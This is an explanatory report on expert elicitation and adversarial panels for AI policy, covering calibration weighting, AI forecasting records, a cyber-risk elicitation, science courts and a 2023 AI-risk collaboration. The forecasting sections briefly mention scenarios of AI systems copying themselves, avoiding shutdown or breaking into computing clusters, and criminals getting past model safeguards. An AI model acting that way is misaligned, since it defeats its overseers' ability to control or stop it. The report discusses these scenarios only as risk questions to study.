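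calibration = probability that χ²(3) is greater than 2N × Σ s ln(s/p)

The sum runs over the four bands, and an empty band adds zero. χ²(3) is a chi-square random variable with 3 degrees of freedom. It roughly describes how far a perfectly calibrated expert's results would stray from the expected shares by luck. The score is the probability that such an expert would do at least this badly. Colson and Cooke prefer the name "statistical accuracy" because engineers who hear "calibration" tend to think someone is adjusting the experts' answers.

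Information measures how narrow the ranges are:

information = average over the test questions of Σ p ln(p/r)

Here r is the share of the plausible range that each band covers. *Calibration scoring under dependent seed variables in Cooke's Classical Model* (2026) describes the plausible range as the smallest interval containing every expert's values and the true answer, plus 10% at each end. If the range runs from 0 to 100, an expert who gives 5, 50 and 95 scores zero, because those values match the assumption that every value in the range is equally likely. Values of 40, 50 and 60 score about 1.1, and values of 47.5, 50 and 52.5 score about 2.4.

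Each expert's weight is proportional to their calibration score times their information score, or zero if their calibration score falls below a cutoff. The analyst scores the experts' combined answers to the test questions as if they came from one more expert, and picks the cutoff that gives the combined answers the highest score.

Suppose two experts each answer ten test questions.

| | Below low | Low to middle | Middle to high | Above high | Calibration | Information | Product |
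|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Expected number of answers | 0.5 | 4.5 | 4.5 | 0.5 | | | |
| Expert A | 1 | 4 | 4 | 1 | 0.83 | 1.2 | 0.99 |
| Expert B | 4 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 0.0001 | 2.4 | 0.0002 |

A's sum is 0.044, and multiplying it by 2N, which is 20, gives 0.89. A chi-square variable with 3 degrees of freedom exceeds that 83% of the time. This is the best possible score on ten questions, because a perfect score would require half an answer in some bands. B's sum is 1.06, which becomes 21.1, and chance would produce a result that bad about once in 10,000 times. B's ranges were much narrower, but seven of the ten true answers fell outside them. Scaling the two products to add up to one gives A 99.98% of the weight, and any ordinary cutoff would leave B with none.

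Calibration largely determines the result of this calculation. Colson and Cooke report that the best expert in a study typically had a calibration score about 890,000 times the worst expert's, while even a twofold difference in information is notable. The scores are also unstable when there are few test questions. If one of A's answers had fallen below the low value instead of between the middle and high ones, A's calibration would have dropped from 0.83 to 0.31. *A Comparison of Prior Elicitation Aggregation using the Classical Method and SHELF* (2020) points out that more test questions give steadier estimates of both calibration and information.

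### Evidence for Cooke's weights

The answers to the real questions in an elicitation seldom become known, so Colson and Cooke tested the weights on the test questions, whose answers are known. The 33 studies they used were run between 2006 and 2015, and each had 4 to 21 experts and 7 to 17 test questions. For each study, they set the weights using 80% of the test questions, checked the combined answers on the other 20%, and repeated this for every possible split. Cooke's weights beat equal weights in 26 of the 33 studies. If the two methods were equally good, a result at least that one-sided would happen about one time in a thousand.

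The measure was calibration multiplied by information. On the held-back questions, the weighted answers were about twice as informative as the equally weighted ones, but their calibration score was only about three-quarters as high. Most of the gain therefore came from narrower ranges, which are useful to an engineer who has to choose the height of a dam. For a question about a rare catastrophe, where the worst error is a range that excludes what actually happens, a government might reasonably prefer the wider equal-weight range.

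*Expert Elicitation and Data Noise Learning for Material Flow Analysis* (2022) objects that earlier comparisons judged Cooke's method by its own weighting formula, on the same questions that had set the weights. Holding questions back avoids reusing them but still judges the method by its own formula. Justin Eggstaff and colleagues' study of older elicitations offers some evidence from a different measure. The median of the weighted answer was closer to the truth than the equal-weight median in 74% of 75 million predictions. These predictions came from repeatedly re-splitting the same 62 studies, so the evidence is weaker than the number suggests.

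Other researchers got weaker results by holding back one question at a time. Robert Clemen found that Cooke's weights did better in 9 of 14 studies, which could easily be chance. Shi-Woei Lin and Chih-Hsing Cheng found an advantage in 28 studies but no significant difference when they extended the analysis to 40. Cooke has replied, including in *Validating Expert Judgment with the Classical Model* (2013), that this test is biased against his weights. Suppose two experts say that a coin lands heads 80% and 20% of the time, and the record has equal numbers of heads and tails. The experts deserve equal weight, so together they predict 50%. If the tester holds back one tail, the remaining record has an extra head, so the first expert looks four times as good as the second and the combined prediction of heads rises to 68%. The tester then scores that prediction against the tail that was held back.

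The argument is correct, but readers should know that Cooke has an interest in the method, since he devised it and co-wrote the main study in its favour. Weighting experts equally is still a reasonable choice when there are few good test questions.

Health and climate agencies have used elicitation where data are scarce. The World Health Organization used 72 experts in 134 overlapping panels to estimate how much of the illness from various germs and toxins comes from food rather than water, animals or other sources. The European Food Safety Authority has published guidance since 2014 that covers both the Sheffield and Cooke methods. Cooke (2022), in *Supplementary Information for Structured Expert Judgment*, lists a similar study of food- and waterborne disease for the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention.

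Ice sheets are a harder case because their collapse has no modern precedent. In 2019 the glaciologist Jonathan Bamber, Cooke and colleagues published experts' estimates of how much melting ice sheets would raise the sea by 2100 if the world warmed by 5 °C. The middle estimate was 51 cm, but the experts gave a 5% chance of more than 178 cm. A planner who saw only the middle estimate would build a much lower sea wall. Nobody can check these estimates until the end of the century. In an earlier ice-sheet study, one of Colson and Cooke's 33, equal weights did better than Cooke's weights on the held-back questions.

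### Forecasts about AI and what happened

In 2022 the Forecasting Research Institute ran a tournament on threats to humanity. The 169 participants were experts in particular risks and "superforecasters", most of whom had ranked in the top 2% for accuracy in a forecasting competition sponsored by a US intelligence research agency. *Announcing "Forecasting Existential Risks"* reports that the median expert estimated a 20% chance of a global catastrophe by 2100 and a 6% chance of human extinction by then, while the median superforecaster estimated 9% and 1%.

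When the Forecasting Research Institute published *What did forecasters get right and wrong*, 38 of the tournament's 172 questions had known answers. The institute has also run a monthly panel since June 2025 (Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025, *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel*). The panel's 339 experts include highly cited computer scientists, economists, policy researchers and technical staff at frontier labs. Sixty superforecasters answer the same questions. The table compares median forecasts from the tournament and the panel with later events.

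| Question and year asked | Experts | Superforecasters | What happened |
|---|---|---|---|
| Will AI win gold at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025? (2022) | 8.6% | 2.3% | Yes, in July 2025 |
| Cost of a kilogram of hydrogen made with renewable electricity in 2024 (2022) | $3.50 | $4.50 | $7.50 |
| Carbon dioxide captured directly from the air in 2024 (2022) | 0.60 million tonnes | 0.32 million tonnes | 0.01 million tonnes |
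| Will AI solve, or substantially help solve, a Millennium Prize Problem by 2030? (2025) | 20.4% | 20.5% | Proof in November 2026, formal recognition still to come |
| Longest software task that AI completes 80% of the time, end of 2026 (April–May 2026) | 3.4 hours | 3.5 hours | 3.1 hours by 8 May 2026 |

Forecasters underestimated progress in AI but overestimated it in climate technology, so general caution about new technology can't explain their errors. Their underestimates of AI have been consistent. Across the mathematics Olympiad and three standard tests of language models, superforecasters had given the actual outcomes an average probability of 9.7%, and experts had given them 24.6%. In 2025 the median expert on the institute's panel expected the best score on the FrontierMath test to reach 75% by 2030. According to the UN panel, it reached 88% in 2026.

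The software-task forecasts come from the Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026). Task length is the time a skilled person needs to complete the task. The record was 1.5 hours when the survey opened on 20 April. Eighteen days later METR, which measures this, published a result for Anthropic's Mythos model that nearly matched the forecast for the whole year.

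The Millennium question shows how much a forecast depends on the question's wording. The Clay Mathematics Institute offers $1 million for each of seven mathematical problems. On 20 November 2026 the mathematician Levent Alpöge announced that he and Anthropic's Claude had proved one of them, the Riemann hypothesis. The next day two organisations behind Lean, a program that checks proofs, and its library endorsed the proof of the classical conjecture, as MoveTheNeedle.news reported in *AI-assisted proof of the Riemann hypothesis passes independent checks* (2026). But the forecasting question counts a problem as solved only when the Clay institute recognises the solution, which takes at least two years from publication. In the Forecasting Research Institute's *A Professional Superforecaster Walks Us Through His AI Progress Forecasts*, the superforecaster Dan Mayland explains that he gave a probability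 of only 2% for 2027 because of this rule, and 40% for 2030. He suspected that the rule had also lowered other people's forecasts. A minister who took "20% by 2030" as the experts' opinion of AI's mathematical ability could have been badly misled, even though each expert had answered the question honestly.

One 20% forecast coming true does not prove it was wrong, since a fifth of such forecasts should come true. Experts also disagreed widely. A quarter put the chance of a solution by 2040 above 81%, and another quarter put it below 30%. The reason to correct for bias is that so many separate AI forecasts missed in the same direction.

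Overall, experts and superforecasters were about equally accurate in the tournament. The group's median forecast was clearly better than a typical individual's, which supports asking several people, but it did not beat a simple extension of the existing trend. Officials who commission a panel on AI capabilities should therefore put a trend line next to the panel's estimate and ask the experts to explain any large difference.

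Critics found another weakness soon after the panel's first report. The institute had asked respondents to predict which of three scenarios, with slow, moderate or rapid AI progress, the average panellist would say in 2030 had come closest to reality. Bouchard (2025), in *A major flaw in the Forecasting Research Institute's "Longitudinal Expert AI Panel"*, objected to making people choose among those three. Others pointed out that a guess about future panellists' opinions is different from the probability that a scenario will happen. The institute changed its wording and now says that the average expert sees a 23% chance of a world "most closely mirroring" the rapid scenario, a weaker claim than a 23% chance that the scenario will happen.

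### From benchmark scores to risk estimates

An official can't tell from forecasts of test scores how much harm a model could do. In *Mapping AI Benchmark Data to Quantitative Risk Estimates Through Expert Elicitation*, Murray, Papadatos and colleagues (2025) tried to estimate risk from test results using the IDEA protocol. They showed cybersecurity experts five exercises from Cybench, a set of 40 hacking exercises that its designers ranked by how long the fastest human team needed to solve each one. Those times ranged from seven minutes to five and a half hours for the five exercises. For each, the experts estimated the chance that a criminal group would succeed in creating and deploying malware if it had an AI model that could solve that exercise but nothing harder.

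Professional forecasters in another study had put the chance without AI at 25%. The cybersecurity experts raised it to 30–35% for the models of late 2024, and to 40–65% for a model that could solve the hardest exercises. These figures apply to one step of an attack, if the criminals have already gained a foothold through fraudulent emails and can get round the model's safeguards.

The raw answers are more informative than the averages. The organisers split the experts into two groups, each with people from public bodies and private companies, and put colleagues in different groups. Some experts left early, and the organisers discarded the answers of two who had misread the question. Only five usable answers remained for the fourth exercise.

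| | Before discussion | After discussion |
|---|---|---|
| Group A | 55%, 40%, 60% | 60%, 55%, 60% |
| Group B | 35%, 32% | 33%, 33% |

Discussion widened the gap between the groups' averages from about 18 percentage points to 25. Group A thought that a capable model would help criminals a lot because many of them lack technical skill. Group B thought that solving isolated puzzles is weak evidence of the ability to run a real attack. Both arguments are sensible, and a controlled trial with novices could settle the disagreement, but more Cybench scores wouldn't. A government that heard from only one group would have received an estimate of 58% or 33% and a false impression that experts agreed.

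The study was a pilot, and Murray and colleagues acknowledge its limits. Experts had 15 minutes per exercise. They saw the exercises in order of difficulty, which some felt pushed their estimates up. Pierre-François Gimenez, a co-author, is also listed as a workshop participant. A later project, *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* (2025), also uses two rounds of estimates but spreads them over a longer period, because fully modeling one attack can take dozens of estimates at each of five levels of AI capability. METR (2025) ran another pilot with the Forecasting Research Institute on what would follow if AI systems automated AI research, partly to find out where experts disagree most.

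None of this work can yet show whether its experts are well calibrated on the question that matters. The malware study used no test questions. A government could add some, but lab staff may already know how their own company's models score, so the best test questions would be about results that a government institute has measured but not yet published. The questions should also differ from one another. If ten of them are about how the next generation of models will score on ten different benchmarks, an expert who expects too little progress will miss most of them, and Cooke's formula will count that one mistake many times. *Calibration scoring under dependent seed variables in Cooke's Classical Model* proposes a correction for this.

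### Strategic answers and private data

Test questions help identify experts who are sincerely overconfident, but not an expert who answers all ten honestly and then biases the one answer that could delay her employer's product. Cooke's method can make this problem worse because one expert may supply practically all of the combined answer. This happened in 12 of Colson and Cooke's 33 studies, where the combined answer had exactly the same scores as the best single expert.

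Suppose five experts believe a criminal group's chance of success with the new model is 30, 38, 40, 42 and 50%. The mean and the median are both 40%. Now suppose the fifth expert works for the lab and says 5% instead of the 50% she believes. The mean falls to 31%, but the median only to 38%. If her answers to the test questions had earned her nearly all the weight, as expert A's did, the combined answer would be about 5%. An analyst could cap the total weight given to any one company's staff, but this would lose some accuracy when those staff are the best judges.

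Experts have more incentive to forecast honestly when the answer will come out soon, because a deliberately skewed forecast then damages their record. This incentive is weakest on the questions where a government most needs help. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Automating Catastrophic Risk Forecasts* (2026) contrasts the institute's expert panel, which put the chance of an AI catastrophe at 0.3% by 2030 and 2% by 2050, with Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, who estimated a 25% chance of human extinction within a few decades. We can't use test questions to determine who is right, because in the 2022 tournament, people's accuracy on short-run questions had almost no relationship with their estimates of long-run risk.

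Averaging can't remove an error that everyone shares, such as outsiders' overestimate of the computing power behind Claude. Estimates that seem independent can also come from one interested source. Mayland said the biggest influence on his forecast for the Millennium problems was Google DeepMind chief executive Demis Hassabis's remark in early 2025 that the company might be a year and a half from solving one. Mayland knew the risk, and describes part of a forecaster's job as working out whether such a person is exaggerating. He thought other panellists had given the remark less weight. But if 20 forecasters had relied on it, their estimates would mostly have been one company's opinion. Asking experts to write down their reasons, as the institute does, lets an analyst spot this.

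Elicitation lets private evidence inform public advice to a limited extent. A lab scientist who has seen an unreleased model's test results can't describe them, but she can give a range that reflects them. The other experts then have to decide how far to trust a range whose basis they can't examine. Her company may also forbid her to answer, since a precise forecast about its next model could itself be a trade secret.

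AI models are another possible source of forecasts, and they have no personal financial stake in the outcome. They were statistically on par with superforecasters on an ongoing test of forecasting questions, according to the Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench*. In a separate contest, ten professionals beat a team of the ten best AI forecasters, but the margin was far from statistically significant, as Wilson (2026) reports in *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results*. The team of all 274 AI forecasters did much worse, which fits Cooke's view that track records matter. The Forecasting Research Institute now publishes forecasts of AI catastrophe by a group of leading models. But the frontier labs train those models and decide how they describe AI risk. A government could reasonably use the models' forecasts as a cheap check on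 a human panel, provided it doesn't rely on a lab's own model to judge that lab's release.

### Publishing answers by affiliation

If a panel publishes separate results for lab staff, academics and other groups, readers can see whether people with a stake in the outcome lean one way. Murphy and colleagues did this in a study whose funders included Open Philanthropy, whose main donor invested in Anthropic. Computer scientists, economists, industry staff and policy specialists gave similar forecasts, with small differences that were rarely significant. This suggests that a company salary doesn't strongly distort forecasts of general progress, but it could also mean that lab staff withheld what they knew, or that private knowledge didn't help much on these questions. The questions mostly covered topics like electricity use and benchmark scores, and an employee has a much stronger reason to shade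 her answer when asked whether her own company's model is too dangerous to release.

The heads of the labs predicted human-level or superhuman AI between 2026 and 2029, while most of the panel's experts expected it later. *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* (Todd, 2026) compared different groups' forecasts with actual progress over the previous 18 months. Superforecasters and the public had underestimated progress the most, AI experts had underestimated it somewhat less, and company leaders had slightly overestimated it. Todd had argued in 2025 that human-level AI might arrive by 2030, so he also has a position to defend, though he reports that his own forecasts were too slow. An official who rejected the lab leaders' forecasts because they help to raise money would have discarded some of the more accurate ones. Published affiliations are most useful for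 checking which groups turn out to be right on each question.

Small panels can't publish each expert's employer beside their answers without revealing who gave them. Murray and colleagues listed most of their participants by name and employer and published the answers anonymously. If they had printed an employer beside each answer, anyone could have identified the one participant from the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency. An expert who expects to be identified may give the answer her employer would like. Broad categories with at least five people in each would lower the risk, but a panel would then need 20 or more experts to cover lab staff, former staff, academics and independent testers. Few people know enough about the hacking abilities of unreleased models to fill those places.

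With enough people, the organisers could publish each group's median estimate before and after the discussion. If the academics moved towards the lab staff and the lab staff didn't move, officials would know to ask what the lab staff had told the academics, and whether anyone outside the company could check it.

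## Adversarial panels and science courts

Averaging experts' answers, as in the malware study, can hide their disagreement. In an adversarial panel, opposing experts instead argue a factual question before neutral judges, as lawyers do in court, or work together under rules both sides have accepted. In the 1970s the US government came close to trying the courtroom version.

### Kantrowitz's court

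Arthur Kantrowitz, a physicist who ran an industrial research laboratory, set out the idea in "Proposal for an Institution for Scientific Judgment", published in *Science* in 1967. It addressed "mixed decisions", which combine unsettled science with moral or political choices and can't wait until scientists agree. According to *Science Court*, a history of the idea by the legal scholar Jurs (2010), Kantrowitz distrusted advisory committees because their members often had preconceived ideas and little public accountability. He wanted to separate the scientific part of a decision from the rest, bar advocates for any side from judging the dispute, and publish the results. In 1975 he added cross-examination and a standing group of distinguished scientists as judges to the proposal, which journalists called the "science court".

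President Ford's administration set up a task force in 1976, with Kantrowitz as chair. Its interim report, *Science Court Experiment* (1976), proposed a procedure that works roughly like this:

1. The court takes a policy issue and extracts the factual questions. "Should we license this nuclear plant?" becomes "How many cancers a year would its radiation cause?"
2. Groups on each side apply to present the case. The court chooses between them much as an agency chooses contractors, and a public grant covers the cost of the first trial.
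3. Each side submits factual statements. Any statement that the other side doesn't challenge becomes a finding.
4. The advocates argue about the remaining statements at a public hearing, under a neutral referee, and cross-examine each other.
5. The judges give an opinion on each challenged statement, or declare that nobody knows enough to decide.
6. The court publishes the agreed facts, the opinions and the gaps, and recommends nothing.

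The judges are established scientists from fields next to the disputed one, so they can follow the argument but are less likely to have taken a side. The task force had "no illusions that this procedure will arrive at the truth" (quoted in Field, *Science Courts*), but it hoped for a defensible account of what scientists knew at the time.

### Minnesota

About 250 people debated the science court proposal at Leesburg, Virginia, in September 1976, and by January the leaders of 28 scientific organisations had endorsed a trial run. Jimmy Carter had supported the general principle as a candidate but had other priorities as president. Kantrowitz later complained that neither politicians nor scientists in Washington would help create an institution they might not control.

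The best chance to hold a science court on a real dispute came in Minnesota. The magazine Rain reported in 1978 that two electricity cooperatives were building a 427-mile high-voltage line from a coal-fired plant in North Dakota across Minnesota farmland. MinnPost's *In the 1970s some Minnesota farmers were very upset about a plan* (2020) describes how farmers opposed the line at hearings and in court, lost, and turned to confrontation. Governor Rudy Perpich proposed a science court on the line's effects on health and safety.

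Tripp (1980), in *Farmers Topple Towers*, gives a protester's account of the science court offered to farmers who opposed a power line. The court would have no legal power. The farmers would have to stop protesting while the cooperatives kept building, so the line would be up by the time the court reported. The farmers agreed to take part if construction stopped. They also wanted the court to consider whether anyone needed the line, and Rain reports that more than 6,500 people gathered to demand both changes. The cooperatives refused to stop building, a mediator could not get an agreement, and the plan had failed by the spring of 1978. Protesters brought down 13 towers, but the cooperatives finished the line.

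Tripp was not neutral, since she ran against Perpich in the 1978 Democratic primary. But the terms she describes explain why the farmers hesitated. If the court had found the line safe, the cooperatives could have presented the finding as approval of the whole project, even though nobody had examined the farmers' other objections. Whether the region needed the line depended partly on a forecast of demand and partly on whose land should bear the burden, and a science court could have examined only the forecast.

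Supporters of the science court said the dispute was too far advanced for a fair test. Banks (1980), in *Science Court Proposal in Retrospect*, reviewed the case and concluded that such a court could help with narrow regulatory questions on which scientists disagree, but not once the controversy has spread to the public. Kantrowitz claimed two successes elsewhere. He said the threat of a science court had led medical societies to change their advice on routine breast X-rays for women under 50, and that the US energy agency had used the procedure to compare designs for fusion reactors.

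### Objections and small trials

The physicist Barry Casper objected that choosing which questions are significant already involves political and value judgements. Allan Mazur, a sociologist on the task force, tested part of this objection by refereeing a similar dispute over power lines in New York State. *Separating Disputes over Facts from Disputes over Values* (Mazur, Marino and Becker, 1981) describes what happened. Two of its three co-authors, Andrew Marino and Robert Becker, were the line's main scientific critics in the dispute.

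Marino and Becker first claimed that fields from such lines "can cause biological effects" and that nobody could show these effects to be harmless. Their opponents replied that no evidence could refute this claim. Marino and Becker then rewrote it as a prediction that people exposed for as little as five years to the field of a 765-kilovolt line would be more likely to differ from unexposed people in growth, signs of stress, heart and nerve function, and behaviour. One opponent still found the prediction too vague and suggested improvements, but two others could now say they thought it was false. The exchange also showed that Marino and Becker had misunderstood an opponent, who had never said biological effects were impossible.

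Mazur and colleagues give other examples of wording that protects a claim from refutation. A critic of supersonic aircraft proposed saying that their exhaust would reduce ozone by "up to 20 percent", which any reduction, however small, would confirm. An AI lab could similarly say that it "found no evidence" that its model gives hackers dangerous help, which can be true even if it barely looked. A referee would ask the lab to predict instead that, in a test both sides had agreed on, novices using the model would break into no more networks than novices using an ordinary search engine.

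The referee's work answers the objection about wording better than it answers Casper's. Mazur could make a question about health testable, but the Minnesota farmers wanted a different question asked. Whoever chooses the questions still strongly influences which facts a government hears, and a neutral referee can't fix that by editing the statements. Letting each side add a few questions of its own would help.

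Other critics thought that a courtroom was a poor place to settle scientific disputes. The law professor Abraham Sofaer argued that adversarial procedures are designed to be fair to the parties rather than to find the truth. The format also assumes two sides. Experts on AI and hacking might think that a model helps novices a lot, helps only professionals, or helps defenders more than attackers, and two advocates can't represent all three views. Equal time also makes a fringe view look like half of the field. The US Climate Working Group of 2025 had a different fault, because it included only one side.

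Critics also feared that people would treat the judges' opinions as final. Some compared the court to the one that tried Galileo, and the sociologist Dorothy Nelkin warned that readers would overlook the qualifications in its findings. Mazur (1993), in *The Science Court*, proposes leaving out the judges. He and Kantrowitz had run small trials at universities, on subjects including leaked chemicals at Love Canal in New York State and the feasibility of President Reagan's missile-defence plans. In these trials, separating fact from policy was never a serious problem. The opponents disagreed on fewer facts than anyone had expected, and nobody could resolve the remaining disputes, usually because the data didn't exist, so judges would have had nothing to add. Mazur found that the most useful results were the lists of agreed and disputed facts.

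Mazur designed and ran some of these trials himself, and a university seminar is much calmer than a fight over a licence, so he is probably somewhat too optimistic. He also found that in every case the side losing the policy fight wanted to take part and the winning side didn't. This finding is more credible because it goes against his own proposal. In New York, the experts who defended the power lines commented on the lists but refused to debate, and one of them worried that a science court might "go wrong".

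Science courts still have supporters. The political theorist Zeynep Pamuk, interviewed in Undark's *Zeynep Pamuk on the Case for Creating Science Courts* (2022), wants citizens to be the judges. Persuasion's *What Happens When the Scientists Disagree?* argues that open debate lets people question scientific claims without accepting or rejecting them wholesale, and lets opposition parties offer informed alternatives. That is a good argument for debating in public, but citizens who judge a policy are making a recommendation, so their verdict should be kept separate from the factual findings.

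### Adversarial collaboration

Mazur's court without judges resembles adversarial collaboration, a method that psychologists developed separately. Each side first shows that it can describe the other's view fairly, and then both agree in advance which data would move them towards the other's position. A neutral person often enforces the rules.

A study of money and happiness shows how this can work. Daniel Kahneman found in 2010 that day-to-day happiness stopped rising with income at about $75,000 a year, but Matthew Killingsworth found in 2021 that it kept rising. With Barbara Mellers as the neutral party, they reanalysed Killingsworth's data together and reported in 2023 that happiness levels off at higher incomes only among the least happy people and keeps rising for everyone else. Both had been partly right, and they resolved the disagreement without collecting new data.

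### The 2023 collaboration on AI risk

The Forecasting Research Institute tried the method on a much harder question, the chance that AI will cause an existential catastrophe by 2100, defined as human extinction or a collapse from which humanity doesn't recover. *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk* (Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues, 2024) reported the results, and a version appeared in the journal *Risk Analysis* as *Belief updating in AI-risk debates* (2025).

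The institute deliberately recruited people who disagreed: 11 sceptics, nine of them superforecasters, and 11 people concerned about AI, mostly safety researchers. For eight weeks in April and May 2023, they argued on an online forum and held one-to-one video calls, mostly moderated, in which each person had to summarise the other's view.

| Median answer | Sceptics | Concerned |
|---|---|---|
| Hours spent on the project | 80 | 31 |
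| AI causes an existential catastrophe by 2100 (at the start) | 0.10% | 25% |
| The same question (at the end) | 0.12% | 20% |
| AI kills more than 60% of people within five years, before 2100 | 1% | 32% |
| AI outperforms humans in over 95% of economically relevant fields by 2100 | 90% | 88% |
| At least one of several severe harms from AI in the next 1,000 years | 30% | 40% |
| Year in which AI replaces humans as the main force shaping the future | 2450 | 2045 |

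Six concerned participants lowered their estimates, but three of them attributed this to how policymakers and the public responded to AI after the release of GPT-4. So the debate itself probably narrowed the gap even less than the table suggests. Each group could summarise the other's arguments well, so misunderstanding doesn't explain much of the disagreement.

Participants also looked for cruxes, the questions whose answers by 2030 would, on average, most change their estimates of the long-run risk. For example, a concerned participant might start at 25% and see a 20% chance of some reassuring event by 2030. Her estimate would fall to 6.2% if the event happened and rise to 29.7% if it didn't. The average of these, weighted by probability, must equal her starting estimate (0.2 × 6.2 + 0.8 × 29.7 = 25). At least half the participants in each group had a question roughly this informative or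 better.

The two groups had different cruxes. The concerned participants cared most about alignment, the problem of making AI systems reliably do what people intend. The sceptics cared most about lethal technologies and signs of AI systems seeking power. One of the best shared cruxes was whether METR or a similar group would find that AI could copy itself, acquire resources and avoid being shut down. On average, the answer would narrow the gap between a typical pair by about 5%, from 22.7 percentage points to 21.5. No single question explained most of the disagreement.

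There was a limit to how much any crux could be expected to change a sceptic's forecast. A sceptic who puts the risk at 0.1% can't consistently expect more than a 10% chance of ever raising that estimate above 1%, because a 10% chance of reaching 1% already accounts for the full 0.1%. Wording was also a problem. On LessWrong, a reader of the Forecasting Research Institute's summary asked whether one criterion meant an AI system whose remaining copies restart any copy that people switch off, or one that breaks into secure computing clusters, which is much harder.

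Open Philanthropy paid for the project, and its staff recommended or approved members of the concerned group. The sceptics also read background essays by Open Philanthropy's co-founder Holden Karnofsky and attended sessions with experts who took AI risk seriously. This asymmetry would, if anything, have pushed the sceptics towards concern, yet they barely moved. This is therefore fairly strong evidence that discussion alone doesn't resolve this question, at least over two months.

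Some sceptics nevertheless regarded a 1% risk as high, and one thought that a 1% chance and a 25% chance of most of humanity dying called for the same policy response. This would show an official that the factual dispute mattered less than it seemed. The two groups also agreed that tests for dangerous abilities were informative, so a government could pay for those tests without deciding which group is right about the risk by 2100.

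### AI 2027 and AI as Normal Technology

Two essays published in April 2025 set up a similar public dispute. *AI 2027*, by the former OpenAI researcher Daniel Kokotajlo and others, described a scenario in which AI systems automate AI research within a few years and soon surpass humans. In *AI as Normal Technology*, the Princeton computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argued that AI would change society over decades, as electricity did, because people and organisations adapt slowly.

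In November 2025, members of both camps published a joint statement of common ground in the magazine *Asterisk*. They agreed that AI would remain a normal technology until someone built "strong AGI", a system with broadly human-level or better abilities, and that such a system would not be normal if it arrived soon. They also agreed that nobody had solved alignment, that AI systems should not control critical infrastructure, and that governments should build the capacity to follow what the labs are doing.

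This is close to the list of agreed facts that Mazur valued most, and it was produced without judges. A referee, though, would have separated the finding that alignment is unsolved from the recommendation to keep AI out of critical systems. Agreement between prominent opponents on either is useful to a minister, but agreement on the recommendation shows only that the two camps share a value. The statement also did not resolve the main factual dispute, which is how soon strong AGI will arrive.

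### A frontier lab as one of the parties

Neither AI exchange had a frontier lab on one side. If a government convened a science court on whether a lab's new model makes serious cyberattacks easier, a lab that was free to release the model anyway would have little reason to attend, because it would already be winning the policy fight. It could also release the model during the hearing, just as the cooperatives would have kept building their line. A government has something to bargain with if it can delay a release or offer a quicker decision to labs that take part.

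The lab would also hold most of the evidence. Ordinary courts can order a party to hand over documents, but the 1976 plan gave the science court no such power. Mazur's conclusion that the remaining disputes usually lack data would be misleading here, because the lab might have the missing data in its files. Access as limited as the EU panel's would not be enough, because an advocate can't cross-examine a company about a test she hasn't seen. Courts in patent cases often let outside experts read trade secrets under an order not to share them. A science court could do the same for test results, though it would have to vet the experts more carefully if the files described working attacks.

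The two sides would have very unequal budgets. A frontier lab can run thousands of tests and present the most favourable results, while its opponent might be a professor with a small grant. The 1976 task force planned to pay for its trial with public money, and a government could do the same for the weaker side. In an AI case, the money would have to cover computing time and engineers as well as the hearing. The weaker side would also need access to the model without its safeguards, which it could get only if the lab consented or the law required it. Critics who depend on such grants would have a reason to keep finding problems. The government could reduce this risk by paying a fixed fee whatever the outcome and publishing the test plan beforehand.

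Rival labs already have the staff, computing power and motive to find a competitor's mistakes, but a rival may exaggerate the danger of a model that threatens its sales. It may also stay silent about a weakness that its own model shares, and under the 1976 rules an unchallenged statement becomes a finding. If two labs both claimed that their safeguards stop skilled attackers, the court would record this as fact because neither had a reason to object. The court would need a third participant with no ties to any lab and the right to challenge any statement, including those both labs accept.

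### Questions that suit the format

An adversarial panel is most useful when the question is narrow and factual, two identifiable groups disagree about it, and the evidence exists or somebody can collect it in time.

| Question | Suitable? | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Does skill at hacking exercises show that a model can help with real break-ins? | Yes | The two groups in the malware study could agree on a trial with novices |
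| Does pretraining loss or a capability index better track what models can do? | Yes, with a neutral referee | OpenAI and Anthropic disagree in public, but both would have to share figures |
| How many operations did a lab use to train a model? | No | An inspector can look it up |
| How likely is AI to cause human extinction by 2100? | Not to settle it | The best shared crux closed about 5% of the gap |
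| Should the government delay the release? | No | The answer depends on values |

For the hacking question, a collaboration would work better than a hearing, because the two groups could design the trial together and agree to accept the result before seeing it. Mazur's referee suits the dispute over pretraining loss. Kaplan and Pachocki have already published their positions, so a referee could begin by asking each which of the other's statements he accepts. A hearing with judges makes more sense when the evidence is complete but hard to interpret, for example when a lab and its critics have the same records of an incident and disagree about whether the model caused it.

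## Letting company experts take part without deciding

A hearing brings in a company as one side of a dispute. Many investigations require working more closely with the company, because only its engineers know how its product works. Public bodies in aviation, ozone protection and cancer research have used company experts while limiting their influence over the conclusions. The EU tried something similar when it drafted a code of practice for AI companies.

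### Crash investigations

The US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) has about 400 employees and investigates about 2,000 aviation accidents and incidents a year, as well as rail, road, sea and pipeline accidents. To handle this workload, it names other organisations as "parties" to an investigation. After an airliner crash, these might be the airline, the aircraft's manufacturer, the engine maker and the pilots' union. By law, the aviation regulator is always a party. NTSB's *The Party System* explains that the board chooses the others, and only for their expertise.

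The parties' staff work in groups, each led by an NTSB investigator. Everyone signs the NTSB's *Certification of Party Representative*, which forbids them to withhold relevant information. Lawyers can't take part, nor can anyone representing insurers or people claiming compensation. Participants need permission to share findings with colleagues outside the investigation. They sign their group's notes from the crash site and write down any objection they couldn't resolve.

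After the fact-finding, an NTSB investigator writes the factual report and the parties check it for errors, but NTSB staff analyse the facts without the parties. Each party may submit its own account of the cause, which goes into the public file. The five board members then vote on the "probable cause" at a public meeting, where the parties may not address them.

The rules haven't always produced full disclosure. After TWA Flight 800 exploded off Long Island in 1996, killing 230 people, investigators suspected that equipment under the central fuel tank had heated the vapour inside. According to Salon's *Crash course in ethics* (1999), Boeing told the NTSB that it had no studies on the question, but it had one on the military version of the 747 and took three years to release it. Boeing blamed a miscommunication between its military and commercial divisions.

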